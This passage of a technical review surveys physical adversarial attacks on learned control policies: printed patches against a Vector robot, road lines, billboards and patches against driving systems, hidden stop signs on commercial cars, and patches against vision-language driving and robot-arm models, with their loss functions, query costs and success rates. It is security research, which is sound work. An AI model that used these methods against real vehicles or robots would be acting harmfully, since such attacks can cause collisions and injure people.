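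A search that follows neighbours can also miss an important region if none of the random starting pixels falls inside it. The paper's limit on the total error of the estimated gradient assumes that this doesn't happen. If the image has d pixels, of which S are important, and the program has found all S, the error is at most

S · C · h² + (d − S) · θ.

C depends on how sharply L curves. The first part of the formula comes from nudging each pixel by h instead of an infinitely small amount, and the second from the pixels the program ignored. With 7,056 pixels, 1,000 of them important, and θ = 0.01, the second part alone allows an error of about 61. The absolute gradients of the important pixels might total as little as 10, so the formula doesn't guarantee a useful estimate. The lost reward in TORCS is better evidence that the method works.

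### One perturbation for many frames

Even 3,500 queries per image are too many for an attacker editing live video. At a millisecond per query, each frame would take 3.5 seconds. Pan and colleagues therefore average the gradients of a few early frames, compute a single perturbation from the average and add it to every later frame. This works because consecutive frames look alike. Reusing one perturbation saves time in a software attack, and a printed patch requires it because the printed pattern can't change from frame to frame.

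The attacker can save more queries by using only the frames on which the Q-values vary most across actions. Vector's Q-values should be much further apart in front of a wall, where one action leads to a crash, than in open space. The next table gives the results for TORCS with a limit of 0.05, measuring every pixel. The query counts leave out the one query per frame needed to compare the Q-values.

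| Frames used to compute the perturbation | Queries | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| All of the first 10 | 141,120 | 9.4 |
| The 2 of the first 10 with the largest variance | 28,224 | 400.8 |
| All of the first 60 | 846,720 | 27.4 |
| The 12 of the first 60 with the largest variance | 169,344 | 30.3 |
| The 12 of the first 60 with the smallest variance | 169,344 | 302.5 |
| None (random noise added after frame 10) | 0 | 581.7 |

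The choice of frames matters, since the 12 frames with the largest variance did almost as well as all 60, and the 12 with the smallest variance did much worse. But using the first 10 frames took fewer queries than choosing 12 out of 60 and left the policy with less reward. Part of this advantage may come from starting the attack 50 frames earlier.

Reusing a perturbation also requires a more accurate gradient. With 40 rounds of adaptive sampling on each of the 12 chosen frames, the reward fell only to 334.4, although 40 rounds had been enough when the attacker treated every frame separately. With 100 rounds, which take about 71,000 queries, the reward fell to 28.7. Running 40 rounds on each of 500 frames takes about 1.8 million queries.

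The same combination was less reliable on other tasks. With the smaller of two limits, it left HalfCheetah's reward unchanged at about 8,260, while measuring the gradient separately for every step reduced the reward to 6,174. With the larger limit, the reused perturbation reduced the reward to 1,498.

None of these query counts is for the robot's patch, where each query has to cover many masks and lighting changes. With ten masks and ten lighting changes, evaluating the objective once means running the policy on 100 images. Using 100 rounds of adaptive sampling would then take about 600,000 runs for a single gradient. A computer with a copy of the policy could do this, but a robot that processes ten images a second would need more than 16 hours.

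### The proof behind frame selection

Pan and colleagues also offer a proof that attacking a frame with a larger variance in Q-values reduces the expected return more. Let D_m be the drop in Q-value when an attack at step m makes the policy choose a worse action, and D_n the drop at a later step n. Seen from the start of the episode, the earlier attack does more damage if

D_m > γ^(n−m) · D_n.

To link variance to damage, the proof also assumes that the frame with the larger variance has the wider range between its best and worst Q-values. This isn't always true. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 10, 0 and 0 at one step, and 11, 5.5 and 0 at the next. The first set has the larger variance, 33.3 compared with 30.3, but forcing the worst action reduces the expected return by 10 at the first step and 11 at the second. With γ = 0.99, the second loss is still 10.9 when discounted to the first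 step, so the attacker should choose the frame with the smaller variance. The gap between the best and worst Q-values would be a more direct guide, and Pan and colleagues note that Lin and colleagues had already selected frames in a similar way in 2017.

The proof is also incomplete when the frame with the larger variance comes later, because it then holds only if the two steps are close together or the later loss is large enough to outweigh the discount. When γ is 0.99, a loss 70 steps later counts for about half as much.

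A more basic problem is that the proof compares attacks on a single frame, whereas the sequential attack computes a perturbation from the chosen frames and adds it to different ones. A frame that is good to attack may not be a good source for a perturbation that has to work on later frames. The TORCS results support selecting frames by variance in that simulator, but the proof doesn't explain why the resulting perturbation works on other frames.

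### How often the patch worked

Pan and colleagues mounted the patches in five positions relative to the robot's view. For each position, they placed the robot at 50 viewing angles from −60° to 60°. The table gives the attack success rate over all the angles.

| Patch | Front | Left | Right | Up | Below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 55% | 33% | 37% | 42% | 48% |
| Black-box | 50% | 29% | 31% | 33% | 38% |

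The patches worked best directly in front of the robot, and their success rate fell by 7 to 22 percentage points when the researchers moved them. The random masks should have made the patch less sensitive to its position, but they only partly worked, possibly because a piece cut from one part of the image didn't suit its new position.

A success rate averaged over all angles doesn't show how success varies with angle. A patch that always worked within 33° of head-on and never beyond would average 55%, the same as one that worked 55% of the time at every angle. The first would be much more useful to an attacker who knows which way the robot will approach.

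The number of trials is also unclear, because neither the paper nor its appendix gives it. Six of the ten figures are odd percentages, which two trials at each of the 50 angles could produce but one could not. If each figure comes from 100 independent trials, the 95% margin of error for the front position is about 10 percentage points. The white-box patch's 5-point lead there could then easily be chance, though the difference between front and left would be hard to explain that way. Repeated trials with the same sheet of paper at neighbouring angles aren't fully independent, so the true uncertainty is larger.

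### Ordinary paper, wrong actions and collisions

Pan and colleagues don't report how Vector behaved with an ordinary sheet of paper in the same places. This comparison matters because the policy has only three actions, so if any unfamiliar object made it choose at random, it would pick the target action a third of the time. Over 100 trials, random choice would usually produce a figure between 24% and 43%, and seven of the ten results lie in that range. The other three, from the two patches in front and the white-box patch below, are clearly higher.

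If the policy copes well with ordinary paper, it would rarely choose the worst action when shown some, and a success rate of 30% would be a real effect of the pattern. The experiment can't show whether this is the case. Pan and colleagues did run a control in TORCS, where random noise didn't reduce the reward. But faint noise over the whole picture is a much smaller disturbance than a sheet of paper that hides part of the scene. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulated aerial images, a plain grey square caused about two-thirds as many failures as the computed pattern.

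The paper doesn't define success for the robot either. It describes the target action as one that "results in suboptimal behavior such as a collision". An attack probably counted as successful if the policy chose the target action from a given position. But the worst action can change as the robot turns. If the target is "left" and the robot now has a wall on its right, turning left may be correct. Unless the researchers updated the target for each angle, some of the successes could therefore be harmless or even helpful.

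If this reading is right, the experiment tested single decisions, with the robot placed by hand. In a closed-loop test, the robot would drive on after each decision and see the patch from a new position. For example, it might need five forward steps in a row to reach the wall, with the patch succeeding 55% of the time at each step. If the steps were independent, the robot would hit the wall in about 5% of attempts. If the patch always worked from some directions and never from others, the figure could be as high as 55%. A wrong turn might also take the patch out of view and end the attack. Pan and colleagues measured lost reward in every simulated task with altered observations, but report neither reward nor the number of collisions for Vector.

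A printed pattern seen from the front made a real robot's policy choose the attacker's action about half the time, more often than random choices would explain. The attacker could compute the pattern without knowing the network's parameters. How often this would cause a crash is unknown.

### Whether this was the first attack on a physical robot

In a paper published in May 2022, Pan and colleagues state that, to their knowledge, they were the first to apply adversarial attacks on deep reinforcement learning to physical robots. *A Malicious Attack on the Machine Learning Policy of a Robotic System* (Clark, Doran and Glisson, 2018) had already evaluated a cyberattack on an autonomous vehicle's learned policy. The 2018 paper's keywords include Q-learning, mobile robots and "indirect attack".

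The claim covers only deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, while standard Q-learning stores its values in a table. If Clark and colleagues used standard Q-learning, their work doesn't contradict the claim. Their work does mean that Vector wasn't the first robot with a policy trained by reinforcement learning to be attacked.

The D'Claw experiment in *Adversarial Skill Learning for Robust Manipulation* (2020) is harder to reconcile with the claim. Its adversary disturbed the robot hand's joints instead of its observations, but it still attacked a physical robot two years before the Vector paper appeared. In their conclusion, Pan and colleagues claim only the first example on a real-world visual navigation robot. This claim is easier to defend, since the D'Claw adversary didn't attack a navigation policy and Clark and colleagues describe a cyberattack, not a printed pattern.

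## Printed patterns against driving systems

Pan and colleagues tested their patch on a small robot that they placed by hand. A roadside pattern has to keep misleading a car that passes at speed, even as the car's steering changes its view of the pattern. *Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns*, by Buddareddygari and colleagues, describes a pattern meant to lead a reinforcement-learning driving policy to a place the attacker has chosen. All the experiments took place in a simulator.

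### Steering a simulated car to a chosen place

The victim drove in CarRacing-v0, a simple racing game seen from above. Its policy received the last four greyscale images and controlled the steering, accelerator and brake. The attacker knew the whole network and could change the appearance of one rectangle, 25 pixels wide and 30 tall, fixed to the ground beside the track.

The attacker first picks a target image, o_target, which shows the car where they want it to be, such as off the road on the right. They then look for the pattern that minimises

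Σ ‖o_t − o_target‖²,

where the sum runs over steps 1 to T. Here o_t is the image at step t without the pattern, and T is the length of the attack, normally 25 steps. No pixel of the pattern may exceed a limit ε. Because every step counts, a pattern that gets the car to the target early scores better than one that gets it there only at the end.

The game provides no gradient, the same difficulty Pan and colleagues faced in their search over friction. Buddareddygari and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to imitate the game, which let them avoid searching by trial and error. One part of the network compresses each image into a short list of numbers and can rebuild the image from it. Another part, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, predicts the next list from the current one and the action.

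The training data came from runs in which the policy drove with random noise added to its actions. Without the noise, the car would rarely have left the track, and the model would have had few examples of the places where the attack was meant to send the car.

The optimisation then repeats these steps:

1. The program calculates where the rectangle appears from the car's current position and pastes the pattern there.
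2. The policy receives this image and chooses an action.
3. The learned model predicts the next image, and the program adds its squared distance from the target image to a running total.
4. The game carries out the action and supplies the real next image.

After T steps, the program adjusts the pattern to reduce the total and restarts from the same position, repeating this 1,000 times. Each prediction starts from a real image, so errors in the learned model don't build up along the route. However, the resulting pattern is optimized for one stretch of track and one starting position.

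Buddareddygari and colleagues tested the attack on a straight road, a left turn and a right turn, and compared it with random patterns. The action error in the table is the mean squared difference between the policy's actions with and without the object.

| Road | Action error: random / computed | Change in reward: random / computed |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.064 / 0.126 | 0% / −17.7% |
| Left turn | 0.069 / 0.138 | 0% / −32.3% |
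| Right turn | 0.046 / 0.062 | −10.7% / −32.2% |

Random patterns changed the policy's actions about half as much as the computed ones on the straight road and the left turn, but did not reduce the car's reward. The computed patterns brought the car to roughly the target position in all three cases, but its heading did not match the target. On the straight road, for example, the target image showed the car completely off the road, but the attacked car was only partly off it.

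The pattern still worked, or worked better, when the researchers moved it closer to the track, but it became less effective when they moved it away and partly out of view. It also had to be bold to outperform a random pattern. At a strength of ε = 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the action error on the straight road was 0.064, the same as with a random pattern. At ε = 0.9 it was 0.126. Increasing T from 25 to 30 steps at ε = 0.9 made the match with the target image slightly worse, mainly because the object moved out of view before the end and the policy received ordinary images again.

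These experiments show that a fixed pattern can steer a simulated car towards a chosen place while the car responds to visual input. They leave out much of what makes printed attacks difficult. The simulation uses an overhead view, so a flat rectangle doesn't grow as the car approaches, and the tests included no printer, lens or changing daylight.

### Black lines on the road

Most attacks on driving systems have targeted networks that learned from examples. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) used only black lines painted on the road. The main target in their closed-loop tests was a network that had learned to imitate human drivers in the simulator CARLA. It converted each camera image, the car's speed and a route command directly into steering, acceleration and braking.

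A pattern of two parallel lines has only three adjustable numbers: position, angle and the gap between the lines. The attacker can therefore search without a gradient, by driving the simulated car over each candidate and recording the result. Each run takes 20 to 40 seconds. For patterns with more adjustable numbers, Boloor and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next candidate.

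Right turns were the easiest to attack. With the best search objective, 95.2% of 600 runs on a right turn ended in a collision, compared with 7.5% on a straight road and none on a left turn. But on the left turn, the car entered the opposite lane in 99.8% of runs. Each run tested a pattern chosen by the search, so these percentages measure how often the search produced a harmful pattern, not how reliably one finished pattern works.

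Boloor and colleagues suspect that the lines worked because the network responded to them as if they were a kerb. On an ordinary right turn, the network output a steering value of +0.58, to the right. With the lines on the road, it output −0.18, to the left, and the strongest responses inside the network resembled those on a left turn, where it steered away from the kerb.

On the straight road, 99% of runs were safe when the attack used the most obvious objective, which is to push the sum of the steering angles as far as possible in one direction. A car that steers right for a second and then left for a second faces straight ahead again, but has moved to the right. Its steering angles add up to zero, so the run scores the same as one in which nothing happened. The imitation-trained driver often corrected itself like this because its training had included randomly shifted starting positions.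 Adding up the absolute differences from normal steering solved the problem, since corrections then count as deviations too.

The researchers also tried to make the car take a different turn at a junction without a collision or other violation. They recorded the steering angles for the turn they wanted, then searched for lines that reproduced them. Success rates ranged from 0% (turning left instead of going straight) to 25.9% (going straight instead of turning right).

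The reinforcement-learning driver that came with CARLA was easier to attack than the imitation-trained one. But it also performed worse in unfamiliar scenes without an attack, so this isn't good evidence that reinforcement learning makes drivers more vulnerable.

### Billboards and recorded video

In *DeepBillboard*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) printed a pattern on a real roadside billboard, 6 feet wide and 4 feet high. They attacked supervised networks trained to predict a human driver's steering angle from a camera image. To design the pattern, they filmed several drives past a blank billboard and searched for one pattern that would increase the steering error over all the frames together. They also favoured printable colours and corrected for how each lighting condition changed them.

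A person then drove past the finished billboard at 20 mph (32 km/h) while a camera recorded the view. The researchers later gave the video to one of the networks and compared its output with its normal steering. This was an open-loop test, because the network never controlled the car.

| Weather and intended direction | Predicted error | Error on the road | Frames above 19.8° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny, left | 23.3° | 8.9° | 32% |
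| Sunny, right | 20.1° | 15.5° | 19% |
| Dusk, left | 42.3° | 26.4° | 100% |
| Dusk, right | 26.5° | 8.5° | 0% |
| Cloudy, left | 9.7° | 4.9° | 0% |
| Cloudy, right | 20.4° | 11.4° | 26% |

On the road, the patterns kept between 32% and 77% of their predicted effect. In total, 268 of 900 frames exceeded the threshold of 19.8°, which Zhou and colleagues chose because they considered it dangerous. They calculate the sideways distance as

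distance = v · t · sin(error),

where v is the speed and t is the time. At 20 mph, an error of 19.8° gives one metre in a third of a second.

This formula treats the steering error as an immediate change in the car's direction, but turned wheels change the direction gradually. One of the study's datasets records the angle of the steering wheel, which in a typical car turns the front wheels only about a fifteenth as far. If the network's output is also a steering-wheel angle, an error of 19.8° would move an ordinary car about 4 cm in a third of a second, not one metre. An error that lasted 1.5 seconds would move it about 77 cm. The dusk result to the left is therefore more worrying than the total of 268 frames, because the error stayed above the threshold throughout the approach.

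The network might also have steered back as the car drifted left and its camera recorded an increasingly unusual view of the lane. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the network may quickly correct an error at the next frame. They included footage of abnormal driving when they computed the pattern, to account for some of these views, but they had no autonomous car to test it on.

A billboard covered in strange colours might also attract attention, so Kong, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *PhysGAN*, made an altered advertising sign that looked almost the same as the original. They trained a generator network to produce the sign and a discriminator network to distinguish it from the real one. The generator was trained both to deceive the discriminator and to increase the victim model's steering error over a whole video clip.

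The attacked models were again supervised steering networks, modified to take 20-frame clips. The average error reached 21.85° with the digitally inserted sign and 19.17° with the printed one. As with DeepBillboard, most of the physical evaluation used recorded driving videos, though Kong and colleagues also ran an online driving test.

### How small errors add up

The number of consecutive errors matters because a single misread image barely moves the car. OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system whose code is public, uses a neural network to find the lane lines in each camera image and a conventional controller to calculate the steering. For some cars, the steering can turn by at most 0.25° every hundredth of a second. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) points out that one badly wrong image can therefore turn the steering by at most 1.25° before the next image arrives.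 At 45 mph (72 km/h), the car moves sideways by no more than 0.3 mm in that time. If the network then finds the lane correctly, the controller steers back and nothing noticeable happens.

If the error continues in the same direction, the steering keeps turning and the car curves more and more sharply. With the steering angle rising at a constant rate, the sideways distance after n images is roughly

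0.3 mm × n³.

The car has drifted 2.4 mm sideways after two images and 82 cm after 14. According to Sato and colleagues, 73.5 cm is enough to take a car out of a typical US highway lane. At 20 images per second, the car drifts that far in 0.7 seconds. If the network were wrong about only every other image, and the steering returned to the centre in between, the car would move about 9 cm in the same time. A controller that responded to the drift would reduce this further. A pattern that misleads the network in half the images can therefore cause much less than half the drift.

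Sato and colleagues designed a printed road patch to cause this kind of continuous error. It used only shades of grey, resembled a dirty road repair, and left any lane lines it covered in place. Unlike a change in friction, it acted through the camera. The attacker had full knowledge of OpenPilot, whose lane-finding network learned from labelled examples rather than by reinforcement learning.

The patch changes the car's path and therefore every later image, so the attacker can't compute it from a recorded drive alone. Buddareddygari and colleagues trained a network to predict the new images. Sato and colleagues instead calculated the car's new position from its steering and a few dimensions, such as the distance between its axles, then shifted the recorded image to match. Because the controller has no useful gradient, they optimised the patch to bend the detected lane lines, which the controller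 would then follow.

In 80 scenarios based on real drives, the patch moved the car sideways by the required distance in at least 97.5% of cases. This took 0.903 seconds or less on average, while drivers typically need about 2.5 seconds to react to a hazard. In a closed-loop simulation with the actual driver-assistance software, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every trial.

A real car also hit dummy obstacles in all ten trials, even with automatic emergency braking switched on. Its control system received the recorded effects of a simulated attack, and there was no patch on the road. The trials show that such steering errors can cause a real collision, but not that a printed patch would produce them in real daylight through a real camera.

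Sato and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on a commercial system, Tesla Autopilot. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent placed white stickers on a road without lane markings, and Autopilot followed the false lane. This mistake is arguably more understandable than leaving a clearly marked lane.

### Stop signs and commercial cars

Similarly, an attack that makes a detector misread a traffic sign may not change how the car drives. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) argues that researchers should evaluate attacks on the whole driving system, including tracking, planning and control, and measure results such as collisions. It tested three existing attacks on four object detectors and identified limitations that kept the attacks from reliably affecting the whole system.

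In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested printed patterns on four commercial cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The cars' sign-recognition systems show drivers the signs that apply to them. Two cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed limit signs. The researchers tried to hide both kinds of sign from the cars with three published methods, including the one Eykholt and colleagues used for their stop-sign stickers. They had no access to the cars' networks, so they computed each pattern on one of two publicly available detectors and relied on it to fool the cars' networks too.

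The tests covered 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector, with three runs each. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Two combinations succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in every run. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which had mostly measured transfer to academic networks. Both successful combinations involved stop signs and the same car, and one used the method of Eykholt and colleagues. Wang and colleagues informed the manufacturer and did not publish which car it was.

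They suggest that much of the difference comes from the cars' memory. In a separate test, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign. The usual methods for tracking objects across images keep an object in memory for at most three seconds.

A car with this kind of memory needs to recognise a sign only once. Suppose a pattern never hides a stop sign during the first half of the approach but always hides it during the second half. The pattern succeeds in 50% of the images, but the attack on the whole system fails every time because the car has already stored the sign and displays it correctly. The same memory helps an attacker whose pattern makes a false sign appear. If that pattern works only during the second half of the approach, it also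 succeeds in 50% of the images, but the car stores the false sign every time.

Wang and colleagues turn this into a formula. They divide the approach into stretches just long enough for the car to store a sign, and let f_j be the attack's success rate in stretch j. The success rates for the whole approach are then

hiding a sign = f₁ · f₂ · … · f_m

showing a false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m).

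With five stretches and a success rate of 50% in each, an attack that hides a sign works 3% of the time, and one that shows a false sign works 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues tested the method of Eykholt and colleagues and measured an average success rate of 56.8% per image when the attacker knew the detector. The method hid the sign in every image from 25 to 30 m away, but in only 10% of images from 5 to 10 m. The formula reduces its overall success rate to 6.6%. It reduces the rates of the other two methods from 87.1% to 45.1% and from 47.5% to 5.2%.

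Memory can't be the whole explanation, because all six attacks on one of the four cars failed even though that car didn't keep a stop sign in memory once the sign was out of sight. The patterns may not have transferred to that car's network. The formula also treats each stretch as independent. If a pattern that works at one distance is likely to work at the next, multiplying the rates makes hiding a sign look harder than it is.

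The researchers drove at only 5 mph (8 km/h) for safety, which may also have made the attacks look weaker because a slow car has more time to recognise a sign. If a car can detect a sign from 30 m and needs one second to store it, the approach contains about 13 one-second stretches at 5 mph but only two at 30 mph. A pattern that works 90% of the time in each stretch would hide the sign throughout the approach 24% of the time at 5 mph and 79% of the time at 30 mph. With three runs per combination, the tests also can't rule out attacks that work occasionally, since three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to 63%.

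Wang and colleagues estimate that their findings apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate counts all sales of five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four. The commercial tests covered only attacks that hide signs. On academic networks, when the attacker doesn't know the detector, their formula gives a success rate of 64.2% for a method that shows false signs and 12.4% for a method by the same researchers that hides real ones. False signs may therefore be the greater risk to commercial cars.

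### Driving models that use language

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, such as a description of the road and a recommended action. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) proposes a camouflage pattern to attack these models and reports that it caused wrong driving commands across several models and viewpoints.

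Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested three driving systems based on vision-language models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, in the CARLA simulator. One pattern, on a bus shelter, was meant to make the model recommend accelerating towards a pedestrian. Another, on a highway billboard, was meant to make it recommend turning right, towards a concrete barrier. The attacker could query the models but not see inside them, and measured how close each answer's meaning was to the desired answer's.

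The models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of images, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% normally. The comparison doesn't include a random pattern of the same size, so it can't separate the effect of the computed design from that of any unusual poster. LeapVAD's results at the crossing suggest that seeing a hazard isn't enough. Its descriptions mentioned a pedestrian or the crossing in 48.2% of the attacked images, but it gave the unsafe recommendation in 68.4%. The two must have occurred together in at least 16.6% of images. (The test only searched for words such as "pedestrian", so a description of a road without pedestrians would also count.)

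Fernandez and colleagues call their experiments closed-loop, but they count success per image and give no collision rate. Their more informative result is that the longest run of unsafe recommendations lasted between 6.2 and 7.8 images on average, or over three seconds at one image every half second. A system that waits for three to five images to agree would not filter out runs this long.

The pattern worked best from 10 to 25 m away and lost its effect within 5 m. A car travelling at 30 km/h needs about 4.4 m to stop on a dry road, even with immediate braking. A correct recommendation at 5 m would therefore leave barely enough room to stop, and too little if the car had already accelerated. Other safety systems, such as automatic emergency braking, might still prevent a collision.

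*ReasonBreak* (2026) reports closed-loop attacks on two versions of Alpamayo, a vision-language-action model that reasons in words before it drives. Attacks on the car's path succeeded in 72.0% of cases against Alpamayo1 and 48.0% against Alpamayo1.5. Successful attacks typically caused new safety violations. Alpamayo1.5 was also somewhat harder to attack through the content of its reasoning (40% to 44% success, compared with 48% to 62% for Alpamayo1) but easier to slow down. *ReasonBreak* suggests that additional training by reinforcement learning may explain both differences.

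## Printed patches against robot arms and drones

A printed pattern on a robot arm's workbench can stay in view for the whole task, because the arm's main camera often doesn't move, while a roadside pattern has only a few seconds to affect a passing car. Most recent attacks on robot arms target vision-language-action models. Researchers mainly test these attacks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tasks called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The Long tasks have the most steps.

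### From an image and an instruction to a movement

OpenVLA is a publicly available vision-language-action model and a frequent target. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, divide its processing into four stages:

1. A vision encoder turns the camera image into features, which are lists of numbers that describe the different parts of the image.
2. A projector converts the features into the form in which a language model represents words.
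3. A language model processes them together with the instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate".
4. An action head turns the result into a movement.

The movement consists of seven numbers. Three change the position of the robot's hand, three change its rotation, and one opens or closes the gripper. OpenVLA divides the range of each position and rotation value into 256 bins and picks the most probable bin, much as an image classifier picks a label.

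OpenVLA learned by imitation. BridgeData V2, one of the usual training sets, contains 60,096 recorded robot runs from 24 environments. Lu and colleagues mention that some developers improve such models further with reinforcement learning, but none of the four robot-arm studies described here reports an attack on a model improved this way.

An attacker can optimise a patch for its effect on any of these stages. The patch can push the features as far as possible from their normal values. It can also draw the language model's attention, the weights that set how much each part of the image contributes when the model processes a word. If the patch takes most of the weight for "bowl", the movement depends less on where the bowl is. The attacker can also optimise the patch only for its effect on the final movement.

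### Pushing the arm away from the right movement

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, optimised patches for their effect on the final movement, assuming an attacker who knows the whole network. An ordinary attack on a classifier, which tries to produce any wrong label, might only shift the output to the neighbouring bin, changing the movement by about 0.007 on the model's scale.

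To cause larger errors, they number the bins from 1/256 to 1 and calculate the average bin, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them:

y_soft = Σ P(bin) · bin.

The attacker then minimises (y_soft − y_far)², where y_far is the end of the range further from the correct action. If the correct value is 0.3, y_far is 1. Shifting all the probability to the next bin lowers the loss only from 0.490 to 0.485, while shifting it to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.01.

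A second loss concerns the direction in which the hand moves:

α · cos(v, v*) + β / ‖v − v*‖.

Here v is the movement with the patch, v* is the correct movement, and α and β weight the two parts. Minimising the first part turns the hand away from the correct direction, and minimising the second increases the size of the error. A third, targeted loss uses cross-entropy to make a chosen action more probable. In the tests, the target was zero movement along one or more axes.

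Wang and colleagues computed each patch on one version of OpenVLA and tested it on four versions, each fine-tuned for a different set of LIBERO tasks. Each set had 500 runs. The table gives the average share of runs in which the robot failed. The first three computed patches target the hand's position.

| Patch | Computed on a simulator-trained model | Computed on a model trained on real-robot data |
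|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Random noise | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| Any wrong bin | 99.5% | 78.8% |
| Furthest action | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong direction | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| Zero movement | 100% | 86.6% |

The paper labels the last column "physical", but all the runs took place in the simulator. The column therefore measures transfer from one version of the model to another, and a patch that passes this test could still fail once printed. The direction-based loss did worse in both columns than aiming for any wrong bin.

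The targeted attack was also less effective when it affected only the hand's rotation about one particular axis, causing 67.6% of runs to fail, compared with over 99% when it affected any one of the three position values. Wang and colleagues suggest that many of the tasks don't need this rotation.

They then tested the patch for the furthest action on a real UR10e arm with a fixed webcam. In 100 trials across three tasks (grasping, placing and manipulating objects), the attack succeeded just over 43% of the time. Unlike Pan and colleagues' test on Vector, which seems to have counted single decisions, this one let the robot attempt whole tasks. During optimisation, the program had only skewed and rotated the patch at random, a limited form of expectation over transformation that omits changes in colour and lighting. This may explain part of the drop from 100%.

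Wang and colleagues don't report how often the real arm failed without a patch or with an ordinary sheet of paper. If it failed as often as the simulated arm in those conditions, the computed pattern would account for only about 15 of the 43 percentage points. The margin of error for 100 independent trials is about 10 points, so the result suggests that the patch works when printed, but its strength is very uncertain.

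Some of the patches looked like the joints of a robot arm. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned from too few kinds of robots and camera positions, which would give arm-like shapes an outsized influence on the output.

### One patch for unfamiliar models

A patch that imitates one robot may not work on a model trained with another. Lu and colleagues therefore looked for a single patch that would transfer to models the attacker has never accessed. The attacker has full access to a surrogate model, OpenVLA, but can't query the victim model. The attack mainly targets image features, because different models may represent images in similar ways.

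To check this, they tried to predict a victim's features from the surrogate's with a linear map, which explained about 65% of the variance. They also prove that if a patch changes the surrogate's features by Δz, it changes the victim's by an amount Δg that satisfies

‖Δg‖ ≥ σ_min · ‖Δz‖ − ε.

The number ε limits the change in the part of the victim's features that the map can't predict, and σ_min is the smallest factor by which the map can scale a change. With σ_min = 0.5, ε = 1 and a change of 10 in the surrogate's features, the victim's features must change by at least 4. If σ_min is close to zero, the formula guarantees nothing. Lu and colleagues found strong agreement only for a limited number of directions, so σ_min for the full map could well be that small, and the transfer tests are better evidence than the proof.

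The patch maximises a score with four parts:

- the total change in the features
- the difference in direction between the features with and without the patch
- the attention that the patch draws from the most important words of the instruction
- the similarity of the patch's features to phrases such as "pick up" and "left", minus their similarity to the current instruction.

Suppose 2% of the attention from the word "bowl" normally falls on the area where the patch will go, and this rises to 35% once the patch is there, a gain of 33 percentage points. The attention part of the score penalises the patch unless its gain exceeds the largest gain anywhere else in the image by at least 10 points. The program also adds a faint change to each training image that weakens the attack, so the patch has to work despite that change.

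Lu and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The full patch left one victim with a success rate of 61.5%. The rate was 62.5% without the attention part and 63.5% without the phrases. Each figure comes from 400 runs, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. Without the two feature parts, the success rate rose to 85.75%. The experiment therefore supports attacking the features but gives little evidence that drawing attention helps.

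The next table gives the victim models' success rates in LIBERO. OpenVLA-oft is a later model built on OpenVLA, while π0 differs from OpenVLA in architecture and training data.

| Victim | No patch | Best earlier patch, simulator-trained surrogate | New patch, simulator-trained surrogate | New patch, real-data surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft, one model for all tasks | 98.25% | 41.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
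| OpenVLA-oft, one model per task set | 97% | 60.75% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92% | 88.5% | 86% | 83.5% |

The patch nearly disabled one model closely related to the surrogate but lowered π0's success rate by less than nine percentage points. The computed pattern may not account for all of that drop. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) later tested the method on π0-FAST, a model related to π0. π0-FAST failed in 26% of runs with the patch, 20.8% with an ordinary picture and 14.5% with nothing added. The ordinary picture therefore raised the failure rate by more than half as much as the patch did.

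Lu and colleagues ran three tasks three times each on a real robot, and the robot failed every time. They call this assessment qualitative and identify the attacked model only as a black box. If these were nine independent trials, nine failures would still be consistent with a true failure rate of about 72%.

They also expect attacks to be harder on a real arm than in simulation, because trajectory smoothing and mechanical redundancy can partly compensate for wrong decisions. For example, if a controller averages the last five commands, a single wrong command to move 5 cm becomes five movements of 1 cm, and the policy can begin correcting the error after the first. But if the patch causes the same wrong command at every step, the average equals that command and smoothing doesn't help. Redundancy means the arm has more ways to move than the task requires, so some errors, such as an unnecessary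 rotation of the hand, don't matter.

Lu and colleagues use this argument to explain why their "physical" patches were weaker than their simulated ones. But both sets of success rates came from the simulator, so a real arm's mechanics can't explain the difference. The surrogate's training data is a more likely cause. These experiments didn't test whether smoothing protects real arms from patches.

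### A patch that looks like an ordinary picture

Han and colleagues make their patch by altering an ordinary picture with a diffusion model, because a sheet of coloured noise on a workbench might attract attention. The attacker places one patch in the camera's view to try to make the victim take a chosen action, such as staying still. The attack has a white-box version and a black-box version, in which the attacker can query the victim but sees only its actions.

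The program makes the patch as follows:

1. It compresses the ordinary picture into a shorter list of numbers, z, and adds noise.
2. It blends z with the version of the picture that the diffusion model would have produced without an attack.
3. It removes a little noise, then shifts the result towards a picture that makes the target action more likely.
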